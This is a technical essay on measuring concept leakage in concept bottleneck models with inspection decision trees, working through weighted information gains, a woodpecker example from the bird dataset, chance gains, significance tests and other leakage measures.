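The second split starts from the groups the first split produced, so its gain measures only new information. This avoids counting the same leakage twice, but it can hide a leaking concept. If "solid breast" and "white breast" leak nearly the same information, the tree splits on whichever is slightly better and may never use the other. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) describe this as a masking effect in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*. A concept that never appears in a soft split may therefore still leak. Removing the concept the tree chose and refitting the sub-tree is one way to check.

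### A leaf with 400 examples

Suppose a leaf holds 400 examples, 200 of class A and 200 of class B, and the sub-tree makes one soft split.

| Group | Class A | Class B | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole leaf | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Above the threshold | 170 | 50 | 0.77 |
| Below the threshold | 30 | 150 | 0.65 |

The groups hold 220 and 180 examples, or 55% and 45% of the leaf. The information gain is

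1.00 − (0.55 × 0.77 + 0.45 × 0.65) ≈ 0.28 bits

The true concepts left 1 bit of uncertainty about the class, and the soft concept removed about 28% of it. Before the split, the tree could only guess in this leaf and was right for 200 of the 400 examples (50%). After the split, it predicts A above the threshold and B below, and is right for 170 + 150 = 320 (80%).

Accuracy and information gain often rise together, but a split can gain information without improving accuracy. Suppose another leaf holds 300 examples of A and 100 of B. A soft split sends 180 of A and 20 of B to one side, and 120 of A and 80 of B to the other. Class A is the majority on both sides, so the tree still predicts A for every example and its accuracy stays at 75%. But the entropy falls from 0.81 bits to an average of 0.72, a gain of 0.09 bits. The soft concept makes the tree's probabilities more informative without changing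 any of its predictions, so someone who looked only for a rise in accuracy would miss this leakage.

The gain is also an average over the examples in the leaf and can differ for individual examples. Sutera and colleagues define a local version, which compares the entropy before a split with the entropy in the group that a particular example enters. In the leaf just described, entropy falls from 0.81 bits to 0.47 for an example in the first group, a local value of 0.34, but rises to 0.97 for an example in the second, a local value of −0.16. The soft concept makes the prediction for that second example less certain, although it helps on average. The local value is therefore more useful for explaining a single prediction.

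### Weighting gains before adding them

To estimate leakage for the whole model, each gain has to count in proportion to the number of examples it affects. If the 400 examples above belong to a dataset of 4,000, the leaf holds 10% of the data and contributes

(400 / 4,000) × 0.28 ≈ 0.028 bits

The other 3,600 examples never reach this split. Knowing the soft concept at this leaf reduces uncertainty about the label by an average of 0.028 bits over all 4,000 examples. The accuracy gain is also smaller overall, because 120 more correct predictions raise accuracy by 30 percentage points within the leaf but by 3 points across all examples.

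Adding the gains without weights gives small leaves far too much influence. Suppose a second leaf in the same tree holds only 20 examples, ten of each class, and a soft split separates them perfectly, for a gain of 1 bit. This small leaf accounts for 78% of the two leaves' unweighted sum of 1.28 bits, but about 15% of their weighted sum of 0.028 + 0.005 = 0.033 bits.

For a tree with N training examples, the estimate is

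total leakage ≈ Σ (n_t / N) · IG_t

where the sum runs over the soft splits, n_t is the number of examples that reach split t, and IG_t is its gain. Splits on hard concepts do not belong in the sum, even when they appear inside a sub-tree, because their information comes from the true concepts. The weights matter within a sub-tree too. If the 220 examples above the threshold split again with a gain of 0.10 bits, the second split contributes (220 / 4,000) × 0.10 = 0.0055 bits. Using the weight of the original leaf would nearly double that figure.

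Research on random forests, which combine many decision trees, uses the same weights to measure how much each input variable matters. In *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests* (2016), Sutera and colleagues write a split's contribution as p(t) · I(Y; X_m | t), the share of examples that reach the split times the information that the variable gives there. They recount a proof that these contributions, added over all variables, equal the mutual information between the variables and the label. The proof assumes unlimited data, fully grown trees, and categorical variables with one branch for each value. Threshold splits on probabilities do not meet those conditions, so the total from an inspection tree covers only the information that its splits capture.

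The same sum can show which concept leaks most. For example, adding the weighted gains of all the soft splits on "solid breast" gives that concept's contribution to the total. Masking still applies, so a low contribution is weaker evidence that a concept leaks little than a high one is that it leaks a lot.

Standard software calculates the weighted quantity. According to *sklearn.tree.DecisionTreeClassifier*, scikit-learn's documentation for a common tree-fitting tool, the `min_impurity_decrease` setting multiplies each gain by N_t / N. But if a sub-tree is fitted separately to a leaf, the software takes N to be the size of that leaf. In the example, it would use 400 instead of 4,000, so the user would have to multiply the result by 400 / 4,000. The user also has to change the impurity measure from the default, Gini, to entropy before reading the gains as information. The tool's built-in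 feature importances can't be used instead, because they are normalized and no longer measure information in bits.

The totals that Ragkousis and Parbhoo report are probably not weighted by each leaf's share of the data. They describe their measure as the total information gain summed across all leaky splits, and neither that description nor their formula for the gain includes such a weight. Checking their code would settle this. The weighting matters because they use the total to compare bird models with different numbers of concepts. Changing the concepts changes the number and size of the global tree's leaves, so an unweighted total could change even if the average leakage per photograph stayed the same.

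### Fifteen paths through a small digit tree

Ragkousis and Parbhoo published their most detailed results on a version of Morpho-MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits with shape measurements, reduced to the digits 6, 8 and 9 and to concepts for length, thickness and width. The global tree has fifteen decision paths. MCBM-Seq, the sequential version of the mixed model, extends three of them with soft splits, and MCBM-Joint, the version for jointly trained concepts, extends six. The table covers every path that at least one version extends. Where a cell lists two gains, the sub-tree contains two soft splits.

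| Path | MCBM-Seq gain (bits) | MCBM-Joint gain (bits) | Global tree accuracy | MCBM-Seq accuracy | MCBM-Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.054, 0.006 | 0.191, 0.191 | 44.82% | 45.76% | 60.45% |
| 7 | 0.111 | none | 37.39% | 41.73% | 37.39% |
| 9 | none | 0.795 | 52.57% | 52.57% | 90.72% |
| 10 | none | 0.715 | 58.29% | 58.29% | 91.49% |
| 13 | none | 0.931 | 39.18% | 39.18% | 81.98% |
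| 14 | 0.230 | 0.968 | 44.91% | 57.70% | 80.65% |
| 15 | none | 0.911 | 55.14% | 55.14% | 84.19% |

Path 14 has the largest gain in both versions. In MCBM-Seq, a split on the probability of "length: large" gains 0.230 bits and raises accuracy from 44.91% to 57.70%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest that this concept could benefit from more information. A finer division of length might work, since "large" covers a third of the length range and the probability may depend on where in that range a digit falls.

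In MCBM-Joint, the gain on path 14 is 0.968 bits and accuracy reaches 80.65%. A split into two groups can gain at most 1 bit, so this gain is close to the maximum. If the leaf's accuracy of 44.91% equals the share of its most common digit, the true concepts leave between 1.37 and 1.54 bits of uncertainty there, depending on how the other two digits divide the rest. The joint concept values remove about two thirds of that uncertainty, compared with roughly a sixth for the sequential values.

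Joint training does not increase the measured leakage everywhere. On path 7, the sequential version finds a useful soft split, but the joint version finds none. This can happen because joint training reduces a loss summed over all the images, which doesn't require improving every leaf. A user who inspects the sequential version therefore can't assume that the joint version of the same model leaks in the same places.

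These figures also show why the gains must be weighted. The MCBM-Joint gains add up to 4.70 bits, but three digits have at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of entropy, so no model could leak 4.70 bits about which digit an image shows. The sum is too large because it treats each leaf as if it held the entire dataset. We can't calculate the correct weighted total without the number of images in each leaf, but a weighted average cannot exceed the largest gain, so the total is at most 0.968 bits for the joint version and 0.230 bits for the sequential version.

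A path without a soft split may still lead to a very mixed leaf. Accuracy on path 6 is only 44.20%, so the true concepts leave plenty of uncertainty there. Neither version extends the path, however, because its soft concepts don't yield an acceptable split. Path 12 has an accuracy of 92.00%, so soft concepts have much less to add there.

One figure in the published results is almost certainly a misprint. The accuracy on path 11 is listed as 99.29% in the global tree and 52.57% in MCBM-Seq, although MCBM-Seq has no soft split on that path. Without a split, the sub-tree is the original leaf and gives every image the same prediction as before, so the accuracy can't change. It stays the same on all the other paths that MCBM-Seq doesn't split. The 52.57% also appears two rows higher, as the accuracy on path 9, so someone probably copied it into the wrong row. The correct value should be 99.29%,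 and the apparent drop is not evidence that leakage damages predictions.

### How the tree separates two woodpeckers

For the bird data, Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept 45 concepts from seven groups: bill shape, breast pattern, and the colours of the wings, upper parts, back, upper tail and breast. With these concepts, the global tree sends the red-bellied and the red-headed woodpecker to the same leaf.

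The two woodpecker species must have the same recorded value for all 45 concepts. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels in this dataset, and the minimum leaf size was 1, so if any concept had differed between the two species, the tree would have split on it and separated them. The true concepts therefore carry no information about which of the two species a photograph shows, and with equal numbers of each, the global tree can classify at most half of their photographs correctly.

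A birdwatcher can tell the two species apart by head colour and back pattern. All About Birds' *Red-headed Woodpecker Similar Species Comparison* describes the adult red-headed woodpecker as having a large red head, a solid black back and a white, unstreaked belly. The red-bellied woodpecker has a white face and a back barred in black and white. The 45 concepts include neither head colour nor back pattern. They do include back colour, but that evidently was not enough to distinguish the birds.

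The sub-tree separates them at a calibrated probability of 70% for "solid breast pattern", with the red-bellied birds below that threshold and the vast majority of the red-headed ones above it. Ragkousis and Parbhoo show other extended paths in the same tree that each separate a pair of species the global tree could not.

After looking at many photographs of the two species, the researchers suggest why the predictor is less confident about red-bellied woodpeckers. The red-headed woodpecker's breast is completely white, so its pattern is clearly solid, while the red-bellied woodpecker's often has orange dots. This would make the lower confidence reasonable, but they present the explanation only as a visually plausible intuition and did not test it.

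### What the woodpecker rule can and cannot tell a reader

Any prediction that passes through this split depends on leakage, because the true concepts are identical for the two species. The leakage reaches the label through the value named "solid breast pattern". The split also shows that the concept set lacks a concept that distinguishes the two species, such as head colour, which an annotator could add.

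The 70% in the rule refers to the predictor's confidence that a bird has a solid breast, not to the share of birds that have one. Ragkousis and Parbhoo write in their main account of the case that red-bellied woodpeckers are less than 70% likely to have this pattern, but their appendix is more careful and refers to the predictor's confidence. The recorded value is the same for every photograph of both species, so the share of red-bellied woodpeckers recorded with a solid breast must be 0% or 100%. Calibration does not change this, because it makes the probabilities right only on average across all the birds.

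The rule also doesn't show that the predictor based its breast probability on the breast. ResNet-18, the network used here, can draw on most or all of a photograph when it computes a concept. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a photograph such networks use, working with the same bird dataset. They restricted a network to computing each concept value from one small patch, so that they could identify the patch. When they trained it on labels shared by the whole species, it used the head as a proxy for concepts about the body, wings and tail. Their network did not produce the woodpecker rule, but a predictor that responds to heads could easily give these two species different breast probabilities, since one has an entirely red head and the other a white face.

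The difference probably comes from what the predictor learned about other birds. The training labels give both woodpeckers the same value for "solid breast pattern", so training did not reward the predictor for telling them apart on this concept. Red-headed woodpeckers may resemble other species with solid breasts because of their plain white breasts, as Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest, or because of their black backs or something else in the photographs. These explanations would all produce the same split, but covering the breast in the photographs and computing the probability again would help to decide between them.

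Even if the predictor does look at the breast, we should use the word "leakage" carefully. Saralajew and colleagues compared the species-level labels with the original annotations, in which one person judged each photograph separately. The two agreed on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Some parts of a bird are not visible in a given photograph, some annotators made mistakes, and the majority vote removed real differences between birds of the same species. For instance, a juvenile red-headed woodpecker has a brown head and a dingy belly, according to All About Birds, but it has the same labels as a typical red-headed woodpecker.

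Suppose a photograph shows a red-bellied woodpecker with obvious orange dots, but the breast pattern recorded for its species is "solid". A predicted probability of 0.6 for "solid" may then describe the breast better than the recorded 1. The tree still counts the information in that 0.6 as leakage, because the working definition compares the prediction with the recorded concept. But the information would be about the breast pattern, and the label would be too coarse to express it. If the probability fell because of the bird's white face instead, it would no longer describe only the breast pattern. The information gain could be the same in both cases.

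The rule also affects very few predictions, because the leaf holds only two of the 200 species, or about 1% of the photographs. With equal numbers of each species, even a perfect split would gain 1 bit in the leaf but add only 0.01 bits to the model's total, and it would raise overall accuracy by about half a percentage point. But for someone trying to identify one of these two woodpeckers, the model's answer depends entirely on that split.

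## When the tree reports too much or too little

Ragkousis and Parbhoo go too far in arguing that, because every sub-tree has the same minimum leaf size as the global tree, a new split can arise "*only* because of the additional leaky information" in the concept probabilities. Leakage, I(y; ĉ | c), is conditioned on all the true concepts, but a leaf fixes only those on its path, c_s. The others, r, can still vary within the leaf and may hold information about the label that the tree could not use. If a soft concept carries the same information in a form the tree can use, the split gains information without any leakage.

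By the chain rule, the size of the error is

I(y; ĉ_k | c_s) − I(y; ĉ_k | c) = I(y; r | c_s) − I(y; r | ĉ_k, c_s)

The right-hand side is the amount by which knowing the soft concept makes the unused true concepts less informative about the label. It is positive when the soft concept and the unused true concepts carry overlapping information about the label, and the tree then shows too much leakage. It is negative when the soft concept helps predict the label mainly in combination with an unused true concept, and the tree then shows too little.

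No published study seems to have tested the claim. The next two counterexamples are reasoned from the definition and use invented numbers, although the published trees for intensive-care patients fit the second.

### Two true concepts that matter only together

Suppose 400 photographs reach a leaf, all of birds with a solid breast. Two concepts not on the path, "crest" and "wing bar", vary among them. A bird of species A has both features or neither, and a bird of species B has exactly one.

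| Crest | Wing bar | Species | Photographs | Probability of "solid breast" above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | A | 100 | 80 |
| yes | yes | A | 100 | 80 |
| no | yes | B | 100 | 20 |
| yes | no | B | 100 | 20 |

A split on "crest" gains nothing because it leaves 100 birds of each species on both sides, and a split on "wing bar" gains nothing either. A soft split at 0.7 puts 160 of A and 40 of B above the threshold, and 40 of A and 160 of B below it, for a gain of 0.28 bits. But "crest" and "wing bar" together determine the species, so H(y | c) is zero and nothing can leak. One more split in the sub-tree can't correct this, because "crest" and "wing bar" each still gain nothing on either side of the soft split.

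Whether this happens depends on the stopping rule. CHAID would stop at this leaf, since neither true concept has a significant relation to the species. CART would also stop if the user required a minimum gain. By default, scikit-learn accepts a split with zero gain, so its tree would divide the birds by crest, then by wing bar, and end with four pure groups if the minimum leaf size was 100 or less.

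The gain of 0.28 bits is a false alarm only under the working definition. Espinosa Zarlenga defines "task leakage" separately for each concept, as occurring when the predicted concept holds more information about the label than its true value does. The true value of "solid breast" is constant here and holds no such information, so all 0.28 bits count as leakage. The split matters for checking whether the value named "solid breast" describes only the breast, but it should be ignored when checking whether the concept set is incomplete, because a search for a missing concept would find nothing.

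### A leaf size that rules out the better split

In the earlier example, the method kept "long beak" hard so that a soft version could not bypass the minimum leaf size. Another soft concept on the path can still bypass it if that concept's probability depends on the beak.

Suppose another leaf has 400 photographs, 200 of each species, and the minimum leaf size is 150. All 100 long-beaked birds are species A, and the other 300 birds include 100 of species A and 200 of species B. A split on "long beak" would gain 0.31 bits, but the tree can't make it because a group of 100 is too small. Suppose also that the predictor is more confident about "solid breast" when the beak is long, and that its confidence is unrelated to species among the short-beaked birds. A threshold on that confidence with all 100 long-beaked birds and 60 of the others above it gives groups of 160 (120 A, 40 B) and 240 (80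 A, 160 B). This split gains 0.12 bits, all of it from beak length.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's trees for the MIMIC-IV intensive-care data show something similar. Their concepts come from SOFA scores, which grade organ-system failure from 0 to 4. They called scores of 0 or 1 normal, 2 or 3 moderate, and 4 severe, and grew the mixed model with four different minimum leaf sizes.

| Minimum leaf size | Soft splits | What the tree does |
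|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | among patients with moderate kidney function, predicts survival with more confidence if the predictor is over 80% sure of "moderate" |
| 70 | none | splits the same patients on the true condition of the heart and circulation |
| 50 | none | fits the data better still, using true concepts only |
| 30 | 2 | includes a rule that patients are more likely to live if the predictor is over 90% sure that kidney function is severe |

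If only the leaf size changed between the first two trees, the cardiovascular split must produce a group of 70 to 149 patients, which is too small for the first tree to allow. A user who saw only that tree would have concluded that the kidney concept leaks and that the concept set was missing something, although a recorded concept could have been used instead. Ragkousis and Parbhoo conclude that the leaf size changes the meaning of the explanations and needs tuning. They are right, but this is hard to reconcile with their claim that only leakage can produce a soft split.

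The second tree does not prove that the kidney concept leaks nothing. After the cardiovascular split, the groups may have been too small to split again. "Moderate" also covers two different SOFA scores, and the predictor's confidence may well depend on which one the patient has. Measuring the soft split separately within each cardiovascular group would help determine whether the kidney concept leaks.

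The rule at a leaf size of 30 contradicts common sense, since severe kidney failure should not improve a patient's chances. Ragkousis and Parbhoo say that such a rule indicates noisy concept annotations. That is not obviously the explanation here, because they calculated the concepts from recorded measurements using a fixed scoring system. The measurements could be noisy, but chance is at least as plausible in groups this small. The mixed model's test accuracy was 82.05%, compared with 81.65% for the hard model. The published accuracies differ in steps of about 0.1 points, which suggests a test set of around 1,000 patients, so the two soft rules together increased the number of correct predictions by about four.

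### Gains that come from chance

A split that has nothing to do with the label still gains a little information in almost any sample, because the two groups never have exactly the same mixture of labels. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the average size of this error. For a variable with r values and a label with s values, estimated mutual information is too high by about (r−1)(s−1)/(2n) in natural units. A split makes two groups, so a worthless split at a threshold chosen in advance gains on average

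(s − 1) / (2n · ln 2) bits

The statistic introduced with CHAID, G = 2n · ln 2 · gain, can be used to test whether a gain is statistically significant. Marinescu (2026) shows in *Mutual Information second order expansion is the Pearson's chi-square statistic* that G is the classical likelihood-ratio statistic for testing independence. When the variables are unrelated and the sample is large, G follows a chi-squared distribution with (r−1)(s−1) degrees of freedom. With two groups and three labels, there are two degrees of freedom and the p-value simplifies to 2^(−n · gain).

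The smallest gain published for the three-digit tree is 0.006 bits, at the second soft split on path 3. Its significance depends on how many images reached that split, which Ragkousis and Parbhoo do not report.

| Images at the split | Average gain of a worthless split (bits) | p-value for a gain of 0.006 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0048 | 0.29 |
| 600 | 0.0024 | 0.08 |
| 1,200 | 0.0012 | 0.007 |

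With 300 images, 0.006 bits is hardly more than an uninformative split would gain by chance. If CHAID ran at the common 5% level, at least 720 images must have reached this split. The evidence is much stronger for the first soft split on the same path, which gained 0.054 bits. If the minimum leaf size was 150 here too, at least 450 images reached that split, and its p-value is below one in ten million.

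These p-values assume a threshold fixed in advance, but the tree searches for the best one. As Strobl, Boulesteix and Augustin (2007) explain in *Unbiased split selection for classification trees based on the Gini Index*, a continuous variable with n distinct values offers n − 1 thresholds, and each gives a useless variable another chance to look good. Their derivation uses Gini impurity, but Strobl (2005), in *Statistical Sources of Variable Selection Bias in Classification Tree Algorithms*, notes that corresponding mechanisms affect information gain.

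A sub-tree is biased towards reporting leakage because a hard concept offers only one possible split, while a soft concept may offer hundreds. If both are useless, the tree will usually split on the soft one. In a simulation with 199 possible thresholds for one continuous variable, *Enhanced Survival Trees* (2025) found that searching over all splits strongly favoured variables with more distinct values.

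Medical researchers have met the same problem when looking for the level of a tumour marker that best separates patients by survival. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, warned that this search produces false positives about 40% of the time instead of 5%, and that a reported p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a genuine 0.05. *PrognoScan*, a database that relates gene activity to patient survival, corrects the smallest p-value P from such a search. The standard form of the correction is

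P_corrected = φ(z) · (z − 1/z) · ln[(1 − ε)² / ε²] + 4φ(z)/z

Here z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability P/2, φ is the standard normal density, and ε is the smallest share of the sample that a threshold may cut off. The minimum leaf size sets ε, so a minimum of 40 examples when splitting a leaf of 400 gives ε = 0.1. If the best soft split in that leaf gains 0.012 bits of information about a two-class label, the uncorrected p-value is 0.01 and the corrected one is 0.16. Searching several soft concepts instead of one would raise the corrected p-value further.

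CHAID applies its own correction, but according to *A regression tree approach to identifying subgroups with differential treatment effects* (2014), it can overcorrect and favour variables that offer few splits. In an inspection tree, those are the hard concepts. CART is therefore likely to show false signs of leakage, and CHAID may miss some real leakage.

### When the minimum leaf size is one

Chance matters most on the bird data, where Ragkousis and Parbhoo used CART with a minimum leaf size of 1. If this minimum is the label predictor's only setting, as they describe it, a sub-tree can keep growing until every leaf holds a single species. As long as the photographs in a leaf have different probabilities, some threshold will separate the species better, because the tree can split off one photograph at a time. When the sub-tree is fully grown, the gains, weighted by the share of the original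 leaf that reaches each split, add up to the original leaf's entropy.

This would happen even if the probabilities were random numbers. If a leaf held equal numbers of two woodpecker species, a fully grown sub-tree would show 1 bit of leakage whatever the concept predictor had learned. On the training photographs, the method would therefore measure H(y | c), the maximum possible leakage, rather than the actual leakage.

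The problem also affects one of the paper's main results. As Ragkousis and Parbhoo added groups of concepts to the bird model, the total gain from soft splits fell, which they take as evidence that leakage falls as a concept set becomes more complete. But adding concepts also leaves fewer species mixed in the same leaf, so a fully grown sub-tree has less to separate, and the gain would fall even if the probabilities were random. The curve is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion, though the conclusion may well be true.

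The test results also suggest that much of the gain on the training photographs was due to chance. With 45 concepts, the soft splits raised test accuracy only from 46.51% to 47.39%. However, the published woodpecker rule uses one threshold and leaves a few birds on the wrong side of it, so the code may have limited the tree's growth in an unreported way. Ragkousis and Parbhoo warn, in their digit experiments, that a minimum leaf size close to 1 can cause overfitting.

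### Leakage that the tree cannot show

Because every concept off the path to a leaf keeps its true value, any leakage through it remains invisible.

The method cannot find leakage through a concept that is irrelevant to the label, because such a concept never enters the global tree, yet information can leak through it as easily as through any other concept. The 2021 odd-and-even experiment is an extreme case. Its concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", were false for every image, so a global tree would be a single leaf with no concepts on its path. The method would soften no concepts and measure zero leakage, although at least 0.11 bits leaked.

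The tree can also miss leakage through the concepts it does soften. Two soft concepts may predict the species only in combination, like "crest" and "wing bar" above, and a search that tries one split at a time will miss both. A large minimum leaf size hides leakage that affects a small group.

### Wrong annotations and wrong leaves

Errors in the concept annotations create apparent leakage, as overly coarse labels may have done for the woodpeckers. Suppose the breast pattern alone determines which of two equally common species a bird belongs to, and annotators record the pattern wrongly for a random 10% of the birds. The recorded concept then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the species. A concept predictor that always outputs the real pattern removes that uncertainty, so the measured leakage is 0.47 bits even though the prediction contains only the breast pattern.

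Errors in the final label have the opposite effect: they make the tree miss some real leakage. If a soft concept separates two species perfectly, its gain is 1 bit. If 10% of the species labels are wrong at random, the gain falls to 0.53 bits.

Further errors arise at test time, when the predicted concepts decide which leaf a photograph goes to. The bird model predicts concepts with 94.82% accuracy. If errors were independent and equally common for every concept, only about 59% of photographs would follow a path of ten concepts without a mistake. The rest could reach a leaf fitted to birds with different true concepts, and any gain measured at that leaf would mix leakage with ordinary concept information.

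Even the correctly routed photographs differ from those used to train the sub-tree. The "solid breast" leaf in the earlier example included a training photograph with a predicted probability of only 0.40. At prediction time, rounding sends such photographs to other leaves, so every photograph that reaches this leaf has a probability of at least 0.5. If the sub-tree splits on this probability at 0.45, the split can show leakage in training, but it cannot affect a prediction unless a person supplies the hard concepts.

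### Checking a gain against chance

The easiest check is to keep each split unchanged and measure its gain on photographs that were not used to train the concept predictor or the tree. These photographs need concept annotations to determine which leaf each one belongs to. Suppose we take the split that gained 0.61 bits on ten photographs in the earlier invented example and test it on 50 new birds of each species, and 30 of A and 20 of B fall above the threshold. The new gain is 0.03 bits, with a p-value of about 0.045, so the soft concept may carry some information, but only about a twentieth of the first estimate. The p-value needs no correction for the search, because the threshold was fixed before the new photographs were used.

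You can also subtract the average chance gain from the result, but only when each combination of group and label has plenty of examples. For the chi-squared test, *Mutual information of Contingency Tables and Related Inequalities* (2014) suggests at least five observations in each. The subtraction can fail badly on sparse data. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), it produced estimates as low as −3.169 bits, although information cannot be negative.

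A permutation test also works in small leaves. It randomly shuffles the soft values among the photographs in one leaf, keeping each photograph's set together and leaving the labels and true concepts unchanged. After each shuffle, it repeats the full search over soft concepts and thresholds and records the best gain. If 12 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real gain, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. This p-value already accounts for the search, because every shuffle repeats it. For a label with two classes, Strobl and colleagues calculated the exact distribution of the best Gini gain, so shuffling is unnecessary if the tree uses Gini.

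A tree with many leaves needs one more correction, because some of them will pass a 5% test by luck. *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features* handled a similar problem by correcting each p-value for the threshold search and then applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across all the tests. This procedure ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no greater than (rank/m) × 0.05, and counts it and all the smaller ones as significant. With 15 leaves, if only one soft split passes, its p-value must be at most 0.0033.

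Some algorithms build the test into the tree. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) describes conditional inference trees, which test which variable is related to the label before looking for a threshold, so having more possible thresholds gives a variable no advantage. *The Power of Unbiased Recursive Partitioning* (2019) compares this approach with several others that separate the two steps. But *Cross-Validated Variable Selection in Tree-Based Methods Improves Predictive Performance* (2015) argues that a significance test is the wrong way to choose variables for prediction. With 10,000 images, a gain of 0.006 bits is highly significant but barely affects the predictions.

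If no spare annotated photographs exist, the leaf's own examples can be divided in half, with one half used to choose the threshold and the other to measure the gain. The halves then swap roles, and the two results are averaged. Statisticians call such trees honest. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2015) introduced the idea for estimating how a treatment affects different groups of people. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) gives the rule that each example's outcome may help to place the splits or to estimate the result within a leaf, but not both. The same division has to apply to the concept predictor, which would otherwise be trained on the annotations of every photograph.

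Honest measurement removes the optimistic bias but leaves less data for both growing the tree and measuring leakage. *Using Recursive Partitioning to Find and Estimate Heterogenous Treatment Effects* (2018) points out that smaller samples produce smaller trees, so real leakage may go undetected. Honesty also doesn't make estimates from very small leaves reliable, according to work reviewed in *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025). When a leaf has only a few photographs of each bird species, collecting more is probably the only good solution.

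### Checking the other true concepts

A gain can pass all these tests and still be a false alarm. The split in the crest and wing-bar example has a G of 154, far larger than chance would produce, and it would reappear on new photographs. The comparison has to hold every true concept fixed to detect this kind of error.

Within the leaf, put together the photographs that have the same value for every true concept. Measure the gain of the soft split separately in each group v, then take the weighted average:

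conditional gain = Σ (n_v / n) · IG_v

Both false alarms disappear because the average gain is zero in each example. In the crest and wing-bar example, each group contains only one species, so every gain is zero. In the long-beak example, the long-beaked birds are all species A, and a third of the short-beaked birds are species A on both sides of the threshold, so the gain is zero in both groups.

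This check needs a lot of data. Each group adds some gain by chance, so in a leaf of n examples with V groups and s labels, an uninformative split shows an average gain of V(s − 1)/(2n · ln 2) bits. For 400 photographs with two species and 50 combinations of true concepts, that is 0.09 bits. A permutation test accounts for this chance gain if it exchanges soft values only between photographs with identical true concepts. Patients in MIMIC-IV can have 3⁶ = 729 combinations of organ conditions, so many groups there would hold only one or two patients and provide no evidence. In the bird data, all photographs of a species share the same concepts, so a global tree that separates every species it can leaves together only species with identical concepts. False alarms from interactions and leaf size therefore should not occur in the bird data, which are the most exposed to chance gains.

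The same groups can be used to look for leakage that the tree cannot show, by softening each concept in turn, whether or not it is on the path, and measuring its conditional gain. Without the groups, a soft "long beak" would gain information simply by revealing which beaks are long. In the odd-and-even experiment, all the images belong to one group, and a soft split on "is a 4" would probably expose the leakage at once. But testing 45 concepts in 100 leaves means 4,500 tests, and about 225 would pass at the 5% level even if nothing leaked, so the Benjamini-Hochberg step matters even more.

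### Repeating the whole procedure

All of these checks examine one concept predictor and one tree. A second predictor, trained on the same photographs from a different random starting point, may be equally accurate but leak through other concepts. The tree can also vary, and Strobl (2008) names this instability as a main problem of recursive partitioning. When two soft concepts are almost equally good for a split, a few photographs can decide which one the tree uses, and everything below that split may change.

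The last check is therefore to retrain the concept predictor with several random seeds, rebuilding the tree each time, and also to rebuild the tree on random resamples of the photographs. The results should include how often each soft split returns and how much its gain varies. The variation can be large. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, information estimates with enough data varied between five seeds by 0.148 bits on average, more than the 0.114 bits that the standard correction for chance removed. Those networks were not concept bottleneck models, but a difference of that size would be larger than most of the gains in the sequential digit tree.

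If "solid breast" leaks in nine runs out of ten, the concept or its annotations probably need attention. If a different concept leaks each time but total leakage stays about the same, the concept set more likely lacks information the label depends on, and the predictor passes that information through whichever concept can carry it.

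## How other leakage measures compare with the tree

The inspection tree shows where leakage occurs, but it softens only the concepts on a path, so it misses leakage through any other concept. Other measures cover every concept and give one score for the whole model. They do not all measure the same quantity, so a model can score zero on one and high on another.

### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

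Parisini and colleagues published the final version of their paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. It proposes two scores. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) measures how much more information about the label a predicted concept carries than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures how much more information predicted concepts carry about one another than the true ones do. For k concepts, the unscaled forms are

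CTL = (1/k) · Σ_i [ I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y) ]

ICL = average over all pairs i, j of [ I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j) ]

Both formulas subtract the information in the true concepts, because a useful concept should carry information about the label, and real concepts are often related to each other.

Suppose a label is true when at least one of two independent concepts is true, and each concept is true half the time. The label then has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and each concept's ground-truth value carries 0.31 bits about it. If joint training turns the predicted value of the first concept into a copy of the label, that value carries all 0.81 bits, a surplus of 0.50. If the model predicts the second concept correctly, its surplus is zero and CTL is 0.25 bits. The copy also carries 0.31 bits about the second concept, although the ground-truth values carry none about each other, so ICL is 0.31 bits.

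Parisini and colleagues consider concepts-task leakage the more serious of the two because it directly raises label accuracy. Interconcept leakage usually matters less, but it can compensate for a wrong concept prediction. If the predictor gets "crest" wrong, the value for another concept may still reveal the crest.

Because CTL is an average, it can hide a badly leaking concept. If one of 112 concepts has a surplus of 0.5 bits and the others have none, CTL is only 0.004. Looking at the difference for each concept is better, and the calculation already produces these values. CTL also counts the same leaked information once for every concept that carries it, and it misses information that two concepts reveal only in combination.

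### Estimating information from nearest neighbours

Simple counts are enough to estimate I(c_i; y). Few photographs share exactly the same predicted value ĉ_i, so Parisini and colleagues estimate I(ĉ_i; y) with KSG, a nearest-neighbour estimator, using three neighbours.

The usual version for a label with separate classes starts with one photograph and finds the three photographs of the same species whose predicted values are closest to its own. The distance to the third sets the size of a neighbourhood. The method then counts the photographs of any species in that neighbourhood, m, and repeats this for every photograph. The estimate is

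I(ĉ_i; y) ≈ ψ(N) + ψ(3) − average of ψ(n_y) − average of ψ(m)

where N is the total number of photographs, n_y is the number that show the same species as the photograph in question, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Dividing the result by ln 2 converts it to bits.

Suppose two species are equally common. If the predicted values separate them completely, each neighbourhood contains only one species, so m is 3 and the estimate is about ln 2, or 1 bit. If the values have nothing to do with species, each neighbourhood contains about as many photographs of one species as of the other, so m is about 6 and the estimate is about ln 2 + ln(3/6) = 0.

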